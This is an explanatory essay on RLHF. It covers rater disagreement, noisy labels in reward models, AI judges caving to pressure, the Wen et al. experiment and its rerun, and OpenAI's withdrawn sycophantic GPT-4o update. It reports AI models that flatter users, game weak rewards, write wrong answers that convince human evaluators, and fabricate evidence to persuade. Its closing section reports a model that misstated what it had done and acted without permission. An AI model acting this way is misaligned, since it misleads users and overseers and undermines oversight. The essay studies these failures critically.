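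Forcing raters to choose can also hide that they would accept either answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people in Malaysia whether each of three answers was acceptable. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two answers were approved by two of the three judges. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and random approval at that rate would have produced about the same result. Still, people who find most answers acceptable have little reason to object when someone swaps one for another.

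Expert raters also disagree. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists score 360 AI answers to mental health prompts using a shared scoring guide. The psychiatrists' consistency was between 0.09 and 0.30, where 1 is perfect and 0.4 is usually the minimum acceptable. They disagreed most about answers on suicide and self-harm. In interviews, they justified their scores by different clinical priorities, such as safety, keeping the person engaged and cultural context. Their disagreement was clearly not random, though three psychiatrists cannot represent the profession.

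Other ratings do seem to reflect no real preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a rater who scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave harm scores of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Those are extreme cases. When raters scored equivalent prompts for harm, 71% of their pairs of scores were within 15 points of each other. A bigger concern for training is that the less consistent raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average, so pooling everyone's ratings would not cancel out the noise. Part of this link may be arithmetic, since the scores of someone who rates nearly everything at 100 can't vary much.

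### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To find out how much label noise matters, Wu flipped a random share of the labels in the roughly 161,000 HH-RLHF training pairs, so that the rejected answer counted as the preferred one, and then trained reward models on them. On untouched pairs, Wu measured how often each model scored the preferred answer higher (accuracy) and how much higher it scored it on average (the margin). Flipping about 16% of the labels halved the margin of a model with 86 million parameters, and flipping about 33% halved the margin of a model with 2 billion. Accuracy hardly changed at these levels.

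The Bradley-Terry formula explains why. Suppose 90% of raters prefer answer A to answer B. Randomly flipping labels pulls the apparent split towards 50–50, which shrinks the reward gap, but A stays ahead until half the labels are flipped. The middle columns of this table give the figures for that example, and the last column gives the accuracy loss Wu measured in the smaller model.

| Labels flipped | Apparent preference for A | Reward gap | Measured loss of accuracy |
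|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.2 | – |
| 10% | 82% | 1.5 | 0.9 points |
| 20% | 74% | 1.0 | 2.5 points |
| 30% | 66% | 0.7 | 4.5 points |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 17.4 points |

Developers can sometimes compensate for a smaller margin. If every score shrinks by the same factor, they can lower β, the strength of the KL penalty. If they don't know that the scores have shrunk, training will probably achieve less. In the experiments of *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the spread of a reward model's scores predicted how much the policy improved, and accuracy alone might not predict this.

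Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers, and scored the picks with the reward model trained on unflipped labels. The benefit over a random pick shrank as the share of flipped labels rose, and vanished at 50%. The models trained on flipped labels still gave their picks higher scores as the number of candidates grew. Wu calls this an illusion of optimisation, but it would happen with any scores, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to be higher than the highest of two.

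Arbitrary labels do less damage than flipped ones, because an arbitrary label is right half the time. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes an experiment in which half the labels were random, so about a quarter of all the labels were wrong. The reward model's accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test, fell from 84% to 76%.

The damage also depends on which labels are wrong. Wu also flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the widest margins and, separately, on the 30% with the narrowest. Flipping the wide-margin pairs left the signal largely intact, while flipping the narrow-margin pairs nearly destroyed it. In the smaller model, flipping the narrow-margin pairs reversed 40% of the rankings on the test pairs, compared with 23% for the wide-margin pairs.

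Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close calls. With the usual loss, the strength of the training signal from each pair is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.05 when the preferred answer is 3 points ahead. A reward model soon learns that refusing to reveal a singer's home address beats revealing it, and after that such pairs barely change it. Close calls continue to adjust its finer distinctions, so if the labels on close calls are all wrong, the model learns those distinctions backwards.

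This can't be the full explanation, because a flipped clear pair pushes hardest (0.95 at a gap of 3), and in the wrong direction. An earlier experiment on the same data set also counts against the claim that close calls matter most. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ranked the pairs by the average margin that ten reward models gave them. Training only on pairs with margins near zero produced a reward model no better than chance. For the lowest fifth, where the ten models on average disagreed with the human label, flipping the labels helped. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) likewise reports a better policy when the reward model learned only from clear pairs. Until someone reconciles these findings, the claim is shaky. Wu's test is also harsher than real indecision, because it reversed every close call, while a rater with no preference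 would reverse only about half.

RLHF does worst when something irrelevant tips the undecided raters. Suppose they pick the longer answer 55% of the time for no good reason. That gives a reward gap of 0.2. If the starting model produces both answers equally often and β is 0.1, the ideal policy will give the longer one 88% of the time. More comparisons of the same kind would only make the 55% estimate more precise. One of Wu's reward models, trained with half its labels flipped, had nothing real to learn but still tended to score longer answers higher, which hints at this danger.

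### The same trick on AI judges

Wu also tried a similar trick on 15 AI raters. Each model chose between two answers and gave its reasons. Wu then calmly congratulated it on preferring the other answer and asked what made that one stronger. Nine models accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33%. The models had an advantage over the human participants, because both answers and their own reasons were still in the conversation. When Wu had them first state only their choice, without reasons, four accepted the false statements much more often. DeepSeek-R1 went from accepting 1.5% of them to accepting 52%. Six others still rejected nearly all of them.

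Open pressure worked far better. Wu correctly restated each model's choice, said that the other answer was much better, and suggested that the model reconsider. The 13 models with usable results gave in at a median rate of 91%. Wu had offered no argument for the change, so this is sycophancy, a tendency to say what pleases the user at the expense of accuracy. The models date from 2025 or earlier and many were small, so the rates may not hold for the best models of late 2026. A judge in a training pipeline also doesn't normally receive anyone's opinion before it decides.

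### Confidence ratings, repeated comparisons and stated criteria

Wu suggests asking raters how confident they are, repeating comparisons to check for consistency, and having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose. The study didn't test any of these, but other researchers have tried versions of all three.

Confidence ratings seem to be informative. Grassi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report a swap when they had been confident in their choice, and the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* were more stable where the first preference was strong. Its reward model was therefore trained only on the strong preferences, which were 291 of the 821 judgements. *ResponseRank* (2025) proposes a less laborious method that infers the strength of a preference from signals such as how long the rater took to answer. It made reward models more accurate,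 but nobody has yet shown that it helps in large-scale training of language models. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) describes a method that uses the answers themselves to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. This method beat ordinary DPO on noisy data.

Repetition costs more, since three judgements per item triple the price. If a rater picks the better answer 80% of the time, the majority of three independent judgements will be right about 90% of the time, but repetition won't correct a bias that all three share. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset of items, to measure how stable the ratings are. In one data set, removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts, but it is not yet known whether this would produce a better reward model.

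Clearer criteria help when raters are answering different questions. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers judged helpfulness and safety separately. Agreement was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on safety, compared with 62% for a single overall preference. The psychiatrists agreed little despite sharing a guide, which suggests that criteria help much less when raters differ over what matters. Zhang and colleagues tried to preserve such differences by training reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better than standard ones at distinguishing pairs of answers that people disagree about from pairs they agree on.

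## Whether RLHF teaches models to persuade instead of being right

A consistent preference among raters for answers that merely look correct could do more harm than random mistakes, which mostly weaken the reward model. A language model might learn to argue well for any answer it gives, right or wrong, just as the robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues found in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) that RLHF made two small models more convincing but hardly more accurate. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll re-examined the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026) and found serious faults in its reading-comprehension half. They corrected and reran one setting, and the result reversed.

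### Being correct and looking correct

Wen and colleagues distinguish three rewards an answer can earn. The true reward is for being correct, which careful experts with unlimited time can usually determine, but their review is too expensive for routine training. The human reward is the judgment of one person who has only a few minutes to evaluate the answer. The training reward is a cheap, automatic approximation of that judgment, usually a reward model's score.

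When over-optimisation causes a gap between the training reward and the human reward, people can often notice it by reading a few answers. One early summarising model scored well on a measure of word overlap, but its summaries were barely readable. A gap between the human reward and the true reward is harder to notice because the answers may also fool the people who check them, including developers who spot-check their own model.

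Fooling people should be harder for a model than exploiting its reward model, though. The policy is trained on the reward, without feedback from the people who will judge it later, so a trick it learns in training must also work on those people to fool them.

### The reading and programming tests

In the reading test, the policy received a question about a long passage, along with two possible answers, and had to choose one and argue for it. The researchers hired 35 evaluators through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. They had dismissed applicants who did badly in a trial round, particularly those who agreed with everything the model wrote. Evaluators saw the passage, the question and the model's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would need about 15 minutes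 to read. Evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict and $1.50 for a wrong one.

In the programming test, the policy wrote short Python programs to solve given problems. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write and run their own test cases. A program counted as truly correct if it passed all the tests supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

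Both policies started as models with about 7 billion parameters that had learned to imitate human-written answers or reference programs. The researchers then trained them further with reinforcement learning, using three different training rewards:

- For reading, a task-specific reward model learned from 8,525 human judgements of arguments about such passages.
- Also for reading, a general reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two AI answers.
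- For programming, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

The programming reward did not use a model of human preferences. Wen and colleagues chose it because students in a pilot study had relied on an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. It correlated with the evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as the evaluators did with each other (0.63), and more strongly than true correctness did (0.49).

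Evaluators judged answers to 250 questions in each test without knowing whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. The table counts false approvals only on questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
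| Reading, general | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

True correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time, and their error rate rose by more than their approval rate. Since the model's answers were about as accurate as before, evaluators must have rejected more correct answers as well as accepted more wrong ones.

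Error rates rose for 71% of the evaluators in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general one and 90% in programming, so a few gullible people can't explain the increase. The evaluators didn't put in less effort either. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

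Wen and colleagues also trained versions of the models with rewards for answers that were actually correct, checked against the answer key for reading and the full set of tests for programming. These models became more accurate, and false approvals rose far less. The reading model's arguments were often unconvincing, since nothing in its reward encouraged good explanations, and evaluators tended to mark them "unsure". This is good evidence that the flawed training rewards, rather than reinforcement learning itself, made the wrong answers persuasive.

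### How wrong answers came to convince

Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were poor. They relied on invented, irrelevant evidence, or began by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. After training, its arguments were coherent. In one example, the question was what would follow from redirecting funds to open-access journals, which are free to read. The model chose the wrong answer and supported it with what looked like quotations, including figures for the gains to the British and Australian economies. Wen and colleagues classify this evidence as fabricated. The evaluator wrote that "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

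Some of the misleading evidence was real but selectively chosen. One story featured the Belphins, a race that turns out to be robots. Both versions of the model wrongly called them aliens, but only the trained one found passages that seemed to prove it. An evaluator who checked the story would have found those passages there.

The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, with fewer helper functions (small, named pieces that each do one job) and more tangled conditions. It also made fewer of the mistakes that the students looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list. The students therefore relied more on their own tests, and the programs were good at passing simple tests. For one problem, the untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the trained model's only 26.8%. The evaluator found the fault in the better program because its layout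 made it easy to see, but approved the worse program after it passed every test the evaluator wrote.

The students' tests had become nearly useless as a check because the model had been trained on similar tests. A reviewer needs some evidence not already used in the training reward.

"Mislead" here describes the effect on people. It doesn't necessarily mean that the model had the right answer and concealed it. Wen and colleagues tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been almost perfect at recognising faulty programs from a model trained to sabotage code, but on their own model it did little better than guessing. Their model may have had no concealed knowledge to detect, and may simply have been wrong in a more convincing way.

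### The story that the reward model never saw

Chandna and colleagues had planned to build on the experiment, and first reran the reading test with the general reward model. As in the original, the reward rose during training while accuracy slipped. But their trained models gave a single letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The published starting model already chose B in 88.5% of cases.

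There are two likely causes in the code. First, neither reading reward model received the passage the questions were about. They received only the question, the two options and the policy's argument, so they could judge whether the argument sounded right but could not check it. Second, the policy did receive the passage, but the code cut it to fewer than 500 tokens. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86% to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what was left.

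The original paper does not discuss either limitation. Its appendix omits the passage from the lists of inputs for both the reward models and the policy, so readers could hardly have spotted the problem there.

A hypothetical example shows why the missing passage matters. Suppose a reward model gives 1 point for a polished argument and, if it can check the passage, 2 points for a correct answer. A policy that can find the correct answer gains more from doing so than from polish, and it can do both. If the reward model can't see the passage, it gives equally polished right and wrong answers the same score, so the policy can raise its score only through polish. If the policy can't see the passage either, it cannot reliably become more accurate, whatever the reward favours.

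Chandna and colleagues then gave the full passage to both models. Llama 2 could not take in such long texts, so they replaced it with the newer Llama 3.1. They also had the policy reason before choosing an answer instead of afterwards. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. The reward now rose along with accuracy, so the reward hacking had disappeared.

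Missing information does not fully explain the original result, however. When the researchers kept the new model and prompts but withheld the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, yet the reward hacking did not return. The new prompts may be part of the reason, because they identified which quotations really appeared in the story, so the reward model could recognise an invented one without seeing the story. Chandna and colleagues also counted reward hacking only when the reward rose and accuracy fell. A policy that became more persuasive while its accuracy stayed at 50% would not count, though it might still fool people.

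### How far the correction reaches

The rerun covered one of the three settings, partly because each run took about three days on eight high-end processors. The task-specific reward model was missing the same passage, so its results are also doubtful, but nobody has tested a corrected version.

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study either. They show that a better-informed policy and reward model produce more correct answers, but not how often people would accept the 28% of answers that are still wrong. Those could be just as convincing as before.

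The programming result is more convincing. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that is hard to read. But the training reward was based on running the programs, so it contained real information about correctness, and Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if the cuts explained most of the effect. The reward was also deliberately weak, and openly described that way, to imitate the few simple tests that hurried reviewers write. Two easy tests are admittedly a poor substitute for a modern reward model, but the result still looks sound as a warning about training on the same shallow checks that reviewers later use.

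Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design. They argued that real raters don't have time to check a long document for every answer, and that human judges in an earlier study of AI debates had not seen the full stories either. They added that shortening texts is common in training software, and that they had never prompted the model to deceive or directly rewarded it for deceiving. Chandna and colleagues answered that the judges in the debate study had other help, including a tool that verified quotations, and that a company that found these faults in its own training would treat them as bugs.

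The reply is somewhat convincing as a description of raters, but less so as a defence of the paper's claim to have studied a standard RLHF setup. A rater with three minutes can still look up one quotation, which the reward model could not. Shortening the policy's passage also does not reflect any limit of human judges.

*The Policy Cliff* (2025), a later theoretical paper, takes the original result at face value. It presents the result as compelling evidence that RLHF can push a model into persuasive sophistry, citing a 9.4-point rise in approval and a 1.8-point fall in correctness. Those figures come from the setting that Chandna and colleagues later reran.

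Both sides accept that optimising for approval creates an incentive to mislead. The critics say this is clear in theory and has already happened in products trained on users' reactions, but they dispute how much misleading behaviour ordinary RLHF with paid raters produces. The experiment and the rerun together suggest that persuasion replaces correctness when neither the model nor its judge has the information to tell right from wrong. Developers can easily avoid this when the evidence is a document that fits in the prompt, but less easily when checking an answer would mean running an experiment or waiting months for an outcome.

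### Training on belief

Later experiments explicitly rewarded persuasion, which makes its side effects easier to measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with AI models set up to change their minds. In one part of the study, they trained a reward model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how far each reply would shift a person's opinion. A chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

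With two open-weight models, this selection increased the average shift in opinion by 2.32 points on a 100-point scale and reduced the accuracy of the models' factual claims by 2.22 points. The loss in accuracy was small, but it occurred even though nobody asked for false claims and no passage was missing. The selected replies also contained more factual claims, which was generally associated with greater persuasion. For models that companies had already trained extensively, the gain in persuasion was much smaller, averaging 0.63 points.

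In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) put models under much stronger pressure to persuade. Small language models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, and another AI model played the juror. The prosecutor had the full list of evidence and was rewarded almost entirely for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction. With a sceptical juror, the prosecutor went from inventing about one claim per trial to more than six.

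A well-informed policy may still fabricate if its reward depends only on the listener's belief. Honest methods such as logical argument were also associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but the reward did not favour them over dishonest ones. The trained models became worse at recognising their own inventions as false, which suggests that some of the fabrication came from confusion rather than deliberate deceit. The best remedy combined guidance on acceptable methods, a few honest examples to imitate, and a penalty for dishonest methods. The effect may differ in size under ordinary RLHF, because the juror was an AI model and the prosecutor had to seek a conviction whatever the evidence.

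*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem. After RLHF, the share of answers that evaluators gave top marks rose sharply to more than 80%, and weasel words and empty rhetoric became more common on political questions. Vague language is a sign of evasion, but it does not show that readers came away with false beliefs.

### People who never learn the right answer

The persuasion problem would be less serious if people learned from experience which AI systems to distrust. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments, reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants answered difficult questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an advisor. In the first two experiments, the advisor was always GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for an assigned answer. Depending on the group,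 its advice on the first four questions was always right, right half the time or always wrong.

When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned to tell the advisors apart. The reliable one persuaded them 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the advisor that was always wrong persuaded participants 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the one that was always right. Similarly, RLHF raters rarely find out whether the answer they preferred was correct.

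These conditions favoured the AI because the researchers had picked questions that people find hard. In the first experiment, participants' initial answers were right only 49% of the time, no better than guessing between the two options. Someone who knows the subject should be harder to mislead. But feedback did not fully protect people who were unsure. The final question in that experiment was one that each participant had been especially uncertain about, and 61% accepted the advisor's answer to it even after seeing the advisor get the previous four questions wrong.

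Participants also struggled to tell why the advisor was wrong, and rated honest error and deliberate deception as about equally likely. Across the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion.

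## The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI had reviewed the model in several ways before releasing it, and some of its testers had been uneasy about it.

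### How OpenAI trained and reviewed the update

OpenAI trained each update much as it had trained InstructGPT, first to imitate good answers and then with reinforcement learning. But the reward now combined several signals, such as whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behavior, and whether users liked it. Engineers usually tested many small changes to this training process separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model for review.

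Before release, a candidate went through four kinds of review. Some details of how the April candidate fared come from *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees.

| Review | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality, on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
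| Expert spot checks | How the model came across in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |
| Safety tests | Mainly whether a malicious user could do harm with it, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Among the best of many candidates |
| Trial with a small share of users | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |

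None of these included a specific test for sycophancy.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

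### The suspected cause

The update added a reward based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It also changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI suspects that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how changes that pass separate tests can fail together. Suppose an honest answer earns 1 point more reward than a flattering one, and three changes each reduce that gap by 0.4 points. The starting model gives both answers equally often, and β, the strength of the KL penalty, is 0.1. With any one change, the honest answer still earns 0.6 points more, and the ideal policy gives it more than 99% of the time. With two changes, the policy gives it 88% of the time. With all three, the flattering answer earns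 0.2 points more, and the policy gives the honest answer only 12% of the time.

A thumbs-up also differs from an RLHF comparison because the user is rating a reply to their own question and usually sees only one answer, with no more candid alternative beside it. A thumbs-down is useful because, as OpenAI points out, it usually means something went wrong, but a thumbs-up can mean either that the answer was good or only that it was pleasant to read.

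OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion inside the company, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. This explanation must be incomplete if the thumbs reward was new in April, because the model had already been pushed towards flattery before then. The version that OpenAI restored, known internally as GG, dated from March, and chief executive Sam Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, which includes GG. It is unclear how new the thumbs data was. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, a shorter note published a few days before the full account, describes such ratings as a regular part of how the company shapes its models.

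### Why OpenAI released it anyway

The update had good test and trial results before its launch, but some expert testers had misgivings. OpenAI relied on the results and launched it, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

Accounts differ on how specific the misgivings were. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the candidate too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if that discussion never became part of the formal review. OpenAI needed better tests if the testers couldn't identify the fault, but if they identified it and were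 overruled, it also needed to give them more authority.

The cases for and against releasing the update both rested on human judgement. The users' judgement was expressed as percentages drawn from many people, while the expert testers had a feeling they found hard to pin down, so the users' results probably looked more solid. But the trial was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on thumbs ratings and then counted thumbs ratings in the trial. A model trained this way should do well on that measure whether or not its answers are any better, as happened with the students' simple tests in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Of the people who tried the GPT-4o update, only the expert testers judged it by a standard other than whether users liked it.

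Flattery may also be hard to notice in a single conversation. Someone whom ChatGPT calls brilliant may think the compliment is deserved, or at least harmless. The pattern becomes obvious once people post their conversations online and see that ChatGPT calls everyone brilliant. This would help explain how trial users could like a model that drew so many complaints within days, although the people who complain publicly are probably not typical users either.

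OpenAI's decision had some justification, since a company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy would release very little, and OpenAI's account doesn't say how often such unease had proved justified. But OpenAI could have postponed the launch and tested the suspicion. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, and its researchers published a set of such tests the following year. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the expert checks.

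### When raters' liking for agreement makes a model more sycophantic

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic had already found sycophancy in five AI assistants from three companies. They also analysed human comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training. Raters were more likely to choose an answer that matched the user's beliefs, even after the researchers controlled for its truthfulness and other qualities.

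A taste for agreement among raters doesn't always make the trained model more sycophantic. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when it does. Suppose a user states a false belief, and divide the answers the starting model might give into those that agree with the user and those that correct the mistake. In the ideal case, RLHF makes agreement more common exactly when the average of

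e^(reward/β)

is higher for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones. With light training, meaning a large β, this comes down to which group has the higher average reward.

The average reward depends in turn on how strongly raters prefer one answer to another. Shapira and colleagues measure this preference in log-odds, which equal the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry formula. A 55–45 split in favour of the agreeing answer gives 0.2, and a 5–95 split gives −2.9. If the reward model can fit the raters' votes, it scores agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones when the mean log-odds across all such pairs is above zero.

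Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons and still produce a reward model that scores correction higher on average. Suppose nine out of ten correcting answers lose to agreeing ones by 55 votes to 45, but the tenth explains the mistake so well that it wins by 95 to 5. The mean log-odds of the agreeing answer winning is about −0.11, so the correcting answers have the higher average reward. Writing a few very good corrections may be a practical way to offset a mild but widespread preference for agreement.

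Heavier training gives more influence to the few highest-scoring answers, which can reverse the result. In another invented example, the starting model agrees with the user half the time. Every answer that corrects the user gets a reward of 1. Answers that agree get 0, except for one in a hundred that is charming enough to get 2.

| β | How often the ideal policy agrees with the user |
|---|---|
| No training | 50% |
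| 1 | 28% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 0.1 | Over 99% |

A developer who tested only the lightly trained versions would conclude that the reward model discourages sycophancy. But with more training, the policy learns to give the charming, sycophantic answer almost every time. The effect is smallest when the starting model strongly favours the factual answer whatever the user believes, because it then produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce.

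Shapira and colleagues tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a wrong suggestion from the user, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure", or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the reward models scored them all. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

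They then used a reward model to pick the best of several ordinary answers to each prompt. As the number of candidates grew, the picks became more sycophantic on prompts where the model scored agreement higher, and less sycophantic on the rest. The scores therefore predicted the direction of the change, which is good support for the theory. This result isn't evidence that a third of the answers in any current product are sycophantic, since every prompt contained a mistake or a challenge from the user.

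Raters might favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that sycophancy will be worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, because that person is the most likely to hold the mistaken belief. ChatGPT's thumbs ratings come from users judging answers to their own prompts, whereas the contractors who ranked answers for InstructGPT mostly judged replies to prompts that OpenAI's customers had written. Nobody has yet tested the conjecture, but if it is right, replacing paid raters with users would strengthen the bias towards agreement, even though users know better what they wanted.

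### A penalty for agreeing with mistakes

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

β × log(average of e^(reward/β) for agreeing answers / the same average for correcting answers),

or zero if this is negative. In the invented example, it is 0.54 points at β = 0.1 and 0.08 points at β = 0.2. Either brings agreement back to the original 50%. At β = 1 no penalty is needed, because training has already made agreement rarer. Of all the policies that are no more sycophantic than the starting model, the penalised one stays closest to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so it should keep most of the other benefits of training.

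The proposal stops training from making sycophancy worse but doesn't remove any already in the starting model. It also needs a program that can detect when a user is mistaken and when an answer endorses the mistake, which is difficult when the endorsement lies in a sympathetic tone or selective facts. A model trained against such a detector may learn to evade it. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average.

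They haven't trained a model with their minimal penalty. They cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when the reward model picked the best of several answers. Reducing sycophancy while keeping a model useful is harder, and it isn't yet known whether the minimal penalty preserves more usefulness than cruder ones do.

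### Measuring sycophancy

After the rollback, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model of late 2025, scored 70% to 85% lower than its predecessor on sycophancy and on encouraging users' delusions. On BrokenMath, a test built from false but plausible versions of competition problems, even the best model in the original evaluation went along with the false claim 29% of the time. Much stronger models have since replaced these, so neither figure measures sycophancy in the models of late 2026.

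Sycophancy scores from different tests aren't comparable, because the tests count different things. SycEval, a 2025 test on mathematical and medical questions, measured a sycophancy rate of 58% across models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. But this includes cases in which the user's objection moved a model from a wrong answer to the right one, which most people wouldn't call sycophancy. Ye and colleagues surveyed 106 experts for a 2026 study and found broad agreement that sycophancy is a serious problem, but disagreement about which behaviors qualify.

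A release review that tests for only one kind of sycophancy can miss others. The April update might well have passed a test of whether a model abandons correct facts, because its most conspicuous fault was lavish praise. Other tests cover this social side of sycophancy, for example by checking whether a model endorses a user's conduct in a personal dispute. Single-prompt tests may also miss effects that build up over time. A 2026 study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found that adapting an assistant to its user over repeated sessions can intensify social sycophancy. In 2025, OpenAI had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

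### Release review since the rollback

OpenAI had previously used its tests for deception and hallucination (inventing facts) mostly to track progress, and seldom to stop a launch. In May 2025 it promised to treat these faults, along with problems with reliability and personality, as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was qualitative and user trials looked good. It also promised to give expert spot checks more weight and to describe the known limitations of minor updates. Some launches would have an extra test phase for users who volunteered to give direct feedback.

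The commercial pressure behind the April decision continued. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. One can't attribute these cases to an update that was available for a few days, and GG, the version OpenAI restored, was also sycophantic. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which was less validating and which outside psychiatrists judged safer. Some users found it cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. The withdrawn update had done well on several measures, including whether users returned daily.

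A clearer sign of change came on 28 September 2026, when news broke that OpenAI had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the model had been due in October. Zeff (2026), in The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, wrote that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that it had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when this might be unsafe.

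This time OpenAI let a behavioral fault outweigh better performance, as it had promised. But the case only partly tests that promise, because GPT-6.1 Astra did badly on tests designed to measure alignment, whereas in 2025 the testers had no numbers to support their concerns. It is still unknown whether OpenAI would now stop a popular model because experienced testers felt that it was slightly off.

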